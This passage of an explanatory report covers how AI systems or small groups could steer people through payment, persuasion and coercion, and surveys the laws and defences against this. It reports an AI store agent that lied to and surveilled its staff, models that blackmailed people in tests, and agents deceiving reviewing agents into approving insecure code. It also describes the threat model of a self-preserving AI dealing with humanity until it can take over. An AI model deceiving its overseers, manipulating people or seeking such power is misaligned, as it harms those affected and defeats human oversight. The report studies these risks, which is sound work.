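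*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions a different step. When wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. The essay accepts that most people might lose their influence, but argues that there is no reason to expect the few who controlled the leading companies and governments to lose theirs, provided their AI systems were honest with them. They would be few enough to make a deal, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make cooperation easier. The essay's rough guess is that a world in which AI did what its developers wanted and everyone still lost power is about a tenth as likely as one in which a small group held extreme power.

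The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised the point about ownership with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud answered that competition would continue even if every AI faithfully served its owner, because owners who held their systems back would fall behind. This matters less if the main competitors can agree on limits. A dozen companies might, as the essay supposes, but thousands probably couldn't.

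Both sides of this argument expect most people to lose bargaining power, but they disagree about who would have it instead. If the essay is right, the actor to worry about is a small group of people with AI, who could use every route except implants.

### Would payment be enough?

A powerful actor might deliberately choose incentives for two reasons. People who gladly accept an offer don't try to escape it, so the payer doesn't need many informers. They also have a reason to defend the arrangement against anyone who wants to end it. Kulveit and colleagues note that oil-funded governments use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army.

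The first advantage is smaller than it sounds. A payer may not have to watch willing workers for rebellion, but still has to watch them for shirking, as with the saleswoman whose effort the firm couldn't see. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. About 37% of the tasks called for photographs as proof, 31% for proof of the worker's identity, and 19% for work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions.

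The second advantage holds only as long as nobody else offers the same benefit. People who receive a generous payment will defend it, but they have no particular reason to be loyal to whoever provides it. A rival who credibly promised to continue the payment could win their support, because they would lose nothing by switching.

Paying large numbers of people is also expensive. Giving a million people $100 a month costs $1.2 billion a year, which a large technology company or a state could afford but a small covert group couldn't. An AI acting for itself would have to earn the money, steal it or get someone to hand it over. It could start small, though, because it might need only a few dozen people with useful skills or positions.

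Paying people to cooperate is much more expensive when the scheme must be kept secret from authorities who would stop it. Suppose 50 people know enough to report a scheme and the police offer $10,000 for information. To keep them all quiet with money alone, the payer has to give each of them at least $10,000, or $500,000 in total, while the police have to pay only one informant. Incentives are therefore much better suited to arrangements that can operate in the open, such as a company's contracts or a state's benefits.

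Competition affects each route differently. Rival persuaders tend to cancel each other out, while influencers who pay people have to outbid each other. Suppose a task is worth 50 to each of two influencers, and people would do it for 11. A single influencer could pay 11 and keep 39 per person, but two could bid the price up to nearly 50 and keep almost nothing. The targets would still be doing what someone else wanted, but they would be paid much better. If rivals threaten the same person, she may face punishment whatever she does, and will probably obey the side she thinks more likely to carry out its threat.

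People may also stop cooperating when the money stops, as the Japanese walkers did within a week. This matters little if the influencer needs a single act, such as a vote or a signature on a contract, but an influencer who needs the behaviour to continue for years has to keep paying.

The payer can stop as well. Bengio and colleagues think that a self-preserving AI and humanity could make a deal that benefited both while each still needed the other. But they expect it to last only until the AI could take over, because deals between parties who could destroy each other depend on neither being sure of winning. People who accepted payment from such an AI would be relying on staying useful to it. If machines later did their work for less, paying them would no longer serve the AI's interests.

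### AI agents as employers

The clearest cases of AI agents hiring people all date from 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Other tasks on RentAHuman included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour.

Many people applied for the work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February, less than three weeks after the site opened. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, and the median pay was $25. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that, by the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July.

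It is much less clear how many of the employers were AI systems. Software posted 99 of the 303 listings, but a person can post through the same channel. In the May sample, the site labelled 72 of the 779 requesters as agents or bots and 676 as human. These labels are a poor guide, because in February nearly every listing was labelled human, including all 99 from software. Even so, people seem to have posted most of the tasks, although the site was built for AI agents.

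Few of the tasks seem to have led to paid work. An *Ars Technica* reporter earned nothing in two days (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). One of the February study's two researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing, sent proof and never got paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. An employer who gets a reputation for not paying will have to offer more to attract workers.

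Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, went further and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. Another agent found a barista for a café the company runs by screening applications and interviewing candidates by phone, according to Fortune (2026).

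According to the same article, the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna could choose whom to hire, but the money, the lease and the contracts depended on the company, which could end the experiment. At RentAHuman's median rate, $100,000 would pay for 4,000 tasks, enough to run a shop but far too little to steer a population. An AI acting for itself would need money that its owners couldn't cut off.

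Luna may also have used more than one route. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, reports that the agent made false statements about the shop and monitored its staff. The summary gives few details, so it is weak evidence of how serious this was.

### How the routes combine

A benefit can turn into a threat without growing. Suppose a woman earns 1,500 a month, and someone offers her 1,600 a month to leave her job and do something else. In the first month, refusing would cost her 100. Five years later her old job is gone and she could earn only 600 elsewhere, so losing the payment would cost her 1,000 a month. The payer still spends 1,600, but she now has ten times as much to lose, so the payer has more power over her and can ask for things she would have refused at the start.

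After five years of payments, "do this or the payments stop" would be a threat on most accounts of the baseline. The payer may never have to say it, because a recipient who knows the payer can stop the payments at will may avoid anything that could cause offence.

AI could make many people dependent at the same time. If it took over most jobs, the alternatives would get worse for everyone, even if the payer hadn't caused this. Kulveit and colleagues see this danger in the most popular remedy for lost wages, having the state tax AI profits and share them out. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. An unconditional payment that everyone received by right would give the state much less leverage. But a government that didn't need its citizens might find it easier to add conditions later.

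Persuasion makes incentives cheaper. In the earlier example, a payment of 11 got 61 people out of 100 to act and cost 671 in total. If a campaign first made acting seem worth 5 more to everyone, a payment of 6 would get the same 61 people to act and cost 366. The influencer would save money if the campaign cost less than 305. The campaign could describe the benefits honestly or exaggerate them. A dishonest influencer could also promise a payment of 50 with no intention of paying it, though this would probably work only once on each person.

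An actor with several routes would therefore have little reason to choose just one. It could persuade the few people whose decisions bind many others, such as ministers and chief executives, because winning their attention is worth a great deal of effort. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that persuades a dictator to help it in return for technology or political advantages. The dictator's existing police and soldiers would then coerce everyone else in the country, even though the AI had threatened nobody.

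To influence larger numbers of people, a company seems more likely to choose payment, as does any AI that could get enough money and whose purposes looked legitimate. Payment already works on strangers, who need to believe only that the money will arrive. A covert group would more often have to rely on persuasion because it costs less. A state has the widest choice, and India's sterilisation drive suggests that it may turn to threats when its offers fail. These are judgements based on the resources each influencer would have, and no study has compared the routes with a very capable AI choosing between them.

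### When the target is another AI

AI systems increasingly check each other's work, so an actor seeking influence may sometimes have to win over a machine. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. In three settings, one agent asked another to approve something that broke the rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent which method to use and compared the results with runs without such an instruction. In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated the time of a meeting.

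| Instruction | Rise in approvals (points) | Got the meeting time it wanted | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without these instructions, the first agent got the meeting time it wanted in 2.7% of negotiations. Persuasion and threats raised this rate a great deal, but often because the agent held out until the talks failed, which left both sides worse off. The coercion runs also had a shorter time limit, which probably inflated their failure rate.

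The ranking doesn't cleanly compare the three methods. The researchers told the persuading agents not to invent anything, but 57% of their conversations in the approval settings contained a false claim. Some models mostly refused to make threats, which lowered the average for coercion. When Smith and colleagues counted only the runs in which the agent followed its instructions, coercion raised approvals by 15.0 points, still less than persuasion at 17.7 and deception at 35.5. All the approval figures are also somewhat inflated, because only the agents told to use influence could try again after a refusal.

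Agents that received threats usually recognised them. In 80% of the cases where they still refused, they openly named the pressure, and they nearly always added that it did not affect their decision. Threats may have had so little effect because a machine has no family or savings to protect. Agents had more trouble with false claims, which they often acted on. Models have also threatened people in laboratory tests, sometimes with blackmail.

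In a fifth setting, two agents worked on research side by side, and one had a hidden instruction to draw the other towards an unproductive line of work. With this instruction, the share of runs in which the second agent changed direction rose by 21.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the effect ranged from undetectable to more than 60 points.

Smith and colleagues didn't test rewards, so their study doesn't show how incentives would have compared. An AI agent has no use for wages, but it usually has a task to finish, and another agent could offer to help with it.

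## What do laws and other defences cover?

It is usually legal for a canvasser to mislead a voter about a tax plan, but paying her $20 for her vote is a crime in almost every democracy. Separate laws cover incentives, propaganda, coercion and brain implants, and most of them predate AI that could influence people. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025.

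### Manipulation

Most propaganda is legal, and American constitutional law protects even most political lies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires governments to ban incitement to violence and propaganda for war. But prosecutions tend to come too late. In 2003, a UN tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the Rwandan radio station RTLM, of inciting genocide, nine years after the station's broadcasts.

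Article 5 of the AI Act is stricter, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that it applies only when four conditions are all met. First, someone must supply or use an AI system. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

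The Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice. The European Parliament's amendments added the other two kinds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines date from February 2025 and are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), so courts may read the law differently.

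The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. On the Commission's reading, it also covers a system that learned to manipulate people because its training rewarded manipulation. The test for material distortion draws on consumer law and excludes minor influence. An authority must show that the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targeted, but doesn't need to prove that anyone's behaviour changed.

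The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or sells fraudulent investments would qualify. The ban does not cover manipulation that is unlikely to do significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapy chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits last.

Political persuasion fits these tests badly. The chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment hid its purpose, but it moved opinions by only about 1 percentage point. Someone who changes her mind about economic policy also hasn't obviously suffered any of the three kinds of harm. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as a factor and mention wider harm to society, so a regulator could argue that secretly changing 100,000 opinions among 10 million users is significant. That case would be hard to win,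 particularly as the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

Under the guidelines, an AI engages in lawful persuasion if it argues openly, uses accurate information and leaves people free to weigh it up. Ordinary advertising is also legal unless it uses the banned techniques.

A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, but loneliness doesn't, even though many lonely people use AI companions. The first ban could still protect lonely people.

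A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Act doesn't apply to national security, to research before a product reaches the market, or to individuals using AI for purely personal purposes. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have fined anyone for AI manipulation. Denmark's digital agency finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, and telemarketing was among the industries it checked (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The EU's AI Office has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models since August. Makers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act,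 putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

So far the AI Office has concentrated on other matters. Its first formal requests for information were about security, testing and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

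Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks this rule if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. This rule could be easier to enforce than the ban on manipulation, because a regulator can test the system directly, whereas a manipulation case requires evidence about what went on in people's minds and what harm followed.

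### Deceptive design

The EU's Digital Services Act has a simpler rule for websites and apps. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort their ability to choose freely, even if this causes no significant harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account.

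Article 25 covers only platforms, and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already governs. In August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of services that face tougher scrutiny (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026), but listed it as a search engine. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), the listing covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that generates conversation. Article 25 therefore probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT's conversations, even though an AI persuades people through conversation.

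### Incentives

Most offers are lawful because people can turn them down and be no worse off. The exceptions are mostly offers to buy things the law doesn't allow anyone to sell, such as votes, official decisions and, in nearly every country, organs.

It can be hard to tell a legal incentive from an illegal one. Under American federal law, paying people to register or vote can lead to up to five years in prison. In October 2024 Elon Musk's political group began giving $1 million each day to someone who had signed its petition, which was open only to registered voters in seven closely contested states. The Justice Department warned that this might be illegal, but a Pennsylvania judge refused to stop it.

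The UN Convention against Corruption requires its members, which include nearly every country, to outlaw bribing public officials, but only to consider outlawing bribes to a private company's staff. That matters if the heads of AI companies become targets for bribery, as some writers on AI risk expect.

Other rules deal with hidden payments. In 2026 a Danish court fined a content company 140,000 kroner (roughly $20,000) for undisclosed advertising and for a video about smuggling alcohol into a festival, according to aera's *New Danish Ruling On Influencers And Marketing To Children* (2026). The EU requires political advertisements to name their sponsor, and in 2025 Google and Meta stopped carrying such advertisements there rather than comply. US federal election law doesn't require creators to disclose payment for praising a candidate, although they have to disclose payment for praising a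 product such as face cream.

Medical research is unusual in having limits on the payment itself. EU law forbids undue financial influence on people in drug trials, and lets researchers pay children only for expenses and lost earnings. American rules require researchers to minimise undue influence but set no maximum payment, so ethics committees decide case by case.

The AI Act can also make an incentive illegal. The European Commission's guidelines describe an AI toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. A child can refuse the rewards without penalty, but the toy exploits the child's age and is likely to cause injury.

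No general rule covers the combined effect of many lawful offers by one actor. The United States once had such a rule for political donations. It capped the total a person could give to all candidates, as well as the amount they could give to each, so a donor could give the maximum to nine candidates for Congress but not to a tenth. The Supreme Court struck down the cap on the total in 2014, reasoning that if a gift is too small to corrupt one candidate, giving to others as well doesn't make it corrupting.

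Some laws cover part of the problem. Competition law can stop a dominant company from using discounts to shut out rivals, though it is meant to protect the market rather than customers' freedom. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their systems as a whole. In 2024, after the European Commission opened a case under that law, TikTok withdrew a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. Each payment was tiny and legal, but the Commission worried that the scheme as a whole could be addictive.

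The AI Act's ban on social scoring also applies across different parts of life. It forbids using AI to score people's behaviour or character over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A powerful actor could try to avoid the ban by calling the scheme a reward, with discounts for high scorers instead of penalties for low ones. Whether this is a reward or a penalty depends on the baseline, and a court might well decide that missing a discount everyone else gets is unfavourable treatment.

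These rules still allow a lot of influence. A company could employ a third of a town, fund its clinic, advertise in its newspaper and openly sponsor its best-known creators. Residents might then avoid offending the company, even though every offer was legal and nobody had made a threat.

### Coercion

The law is clearest about private coercion. Extortion, blackmail and kidnapping are crimes nearly everywhere, and victims can ask the police to use the state's much greater power against the coercer.

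That protection fails when the state does the coercing. Human rights treaties forbid torture, forced labour and coercion that impairs a person's freedom of belief, but allow governments to use many other threats. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech rules that fined parents who refused standard childhood vaccinations and kept unvaccinated children out of nursery school. Governments can also suspend some rights in an emergency.

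Courts may fail to protect people when they most need it. In April 1976, the month India's government turned to coercion in its sterilisation drive, the country's Supreme Court ruled by four to one that people detained by the government couldn't challenge their detention during the state of emergency. India later amended its constitution so that a government could no longer suspend the right to life and liberty.

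International courts rely on governments to carry out their rulings. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The Russian authorities used facial recognition to find him, and a Russian court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but Russia had by then left the human rights system that the court oversees, so the ruling did little to restrain its police.

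The AI Act limits how far European police can use facial recognition to raise the chance of catching people. Article 5, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows police to use it live in public places only for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks or locating suspects in serious crimes. They could not use it to identify everyone at a peaceful march. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in urgent cases police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

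But police can search recordings of the march afterwards. The Act regulates that less strictly, as a high-risk use. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, although data protection and human rights law still apply. Security agencies can avoid both sets of rules when they act for national security.

Many countries also require soldiers to refuse clearly criminal orders, which gives some legal backing to the kind of refusal that has brought down rulers. A machine will refuse such orders only if its makers design it to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers and governments adopt rules against using AI to help with coups, but a leader who controls the developers could get those rules removed.

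### Implants

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain data in its constitution. The amendment requires technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to especially protect brain activity and information from it.

The first major case concerned Insight, a headset sold by the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought one, and it recorded his brain's electrical activity and stored the data on Emotiv's servers. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data, holding that such research needed his specific consent. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

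UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. It also asks governments to regulate products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction.

American states that protect neural data have mostly done so by extending their privacy laws. Colorado and California added neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law, however, covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. California's excludes anything a company infers from other sources, such as a camera that reads facial expressions.

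A larger gap is that privacy laws regulate reading the brain, whereas someone trying to steer behaviour would want to stimulate it. Suppose a company secretly updated a patient's stimulator to deliver a pulse of reward whenever he opened the company's app. The device would need a signal that the app was open, but it wouldn't have to record brain activity. Medical device rules offer better protection, because American manufacturers need approval for changes that affect an implant's safety or effectiveness. But these rules depend on the company reporting the change or someone finding it. Chile's broader wording might also cover the pulse.

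The European Commission considers that the AI Act's ban on manipulation can also apply to brain devices. Its example is a game headset whose AI secretly trains players' brains to reveal information such as bank details. As with other manipulation, the ban would require significant harm. A pulse to the brain that only made someone read a different newspaper might not cause such harm.

### Warning people

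Laws work slowly, so researchers have also looked for ways to make people harder to manipulate. Labels saying that AI wrote a message do little, but a warning about motives seems to do more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a paragraph explaining that such systems can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

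The warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37 to 59). In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which side it would take. This extra information made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

The effect looks more modest in points. The pooled reduction was 2.1 on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4), while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4. That is well short of half because the two calculations weight the experiments differently. The second experiment's result for the general warning was only borderline significant on its own.

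Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and people who saw the same paragraph every day might stop noticing it. The warning's effect may also depend on the subject. In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI aimed to persuade them didn't detectably make it less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they caution that factual beliefs may respond differently. They also haven't shown whether a warning makes people more discerning or makes them equally resistant to a chatbot that gives sound advice about vaccines.

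### Requiring accuracy

Another defence is to restrict what the AI can say. As described earlier, Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as good at arguing against them. The table compares the restricted version with the ordinary one and with four newer models that the researchers allowed to invent evidence.

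| AI told to promote a conspiracy theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI that had to be accurate didn't follow its instruction to argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Participants in those conversations came to believe the theory much less. GPT-5.2 didn't follow the instruction to argue for the theory most of the time, even when it wasn't told to be accurate. When the GPT-4o that had to be accurate did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

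Lies were only part of what made the AI persuasive. Even the most accurate quarter of the ordinary GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. An AI can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. For example, it could truthfully list every reported side effect of a vaccine without saying how rare they are.

Even an honest persuader can do harm this way. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Checking each claim separately would find nothing wrong in either case. EU consumer law recognises that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, and the Commission treats that law as a guide to the AI Act. But an authority would still have to identify what the AI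 left out and show that the omission was likely to cause significant harm.

An influencer with a copy of an open model can also leave out the instruction to be accurate. The AI Act's manipulation ban covers openly released systems too, but regulators would have to find out who was using one before they could enforce it.
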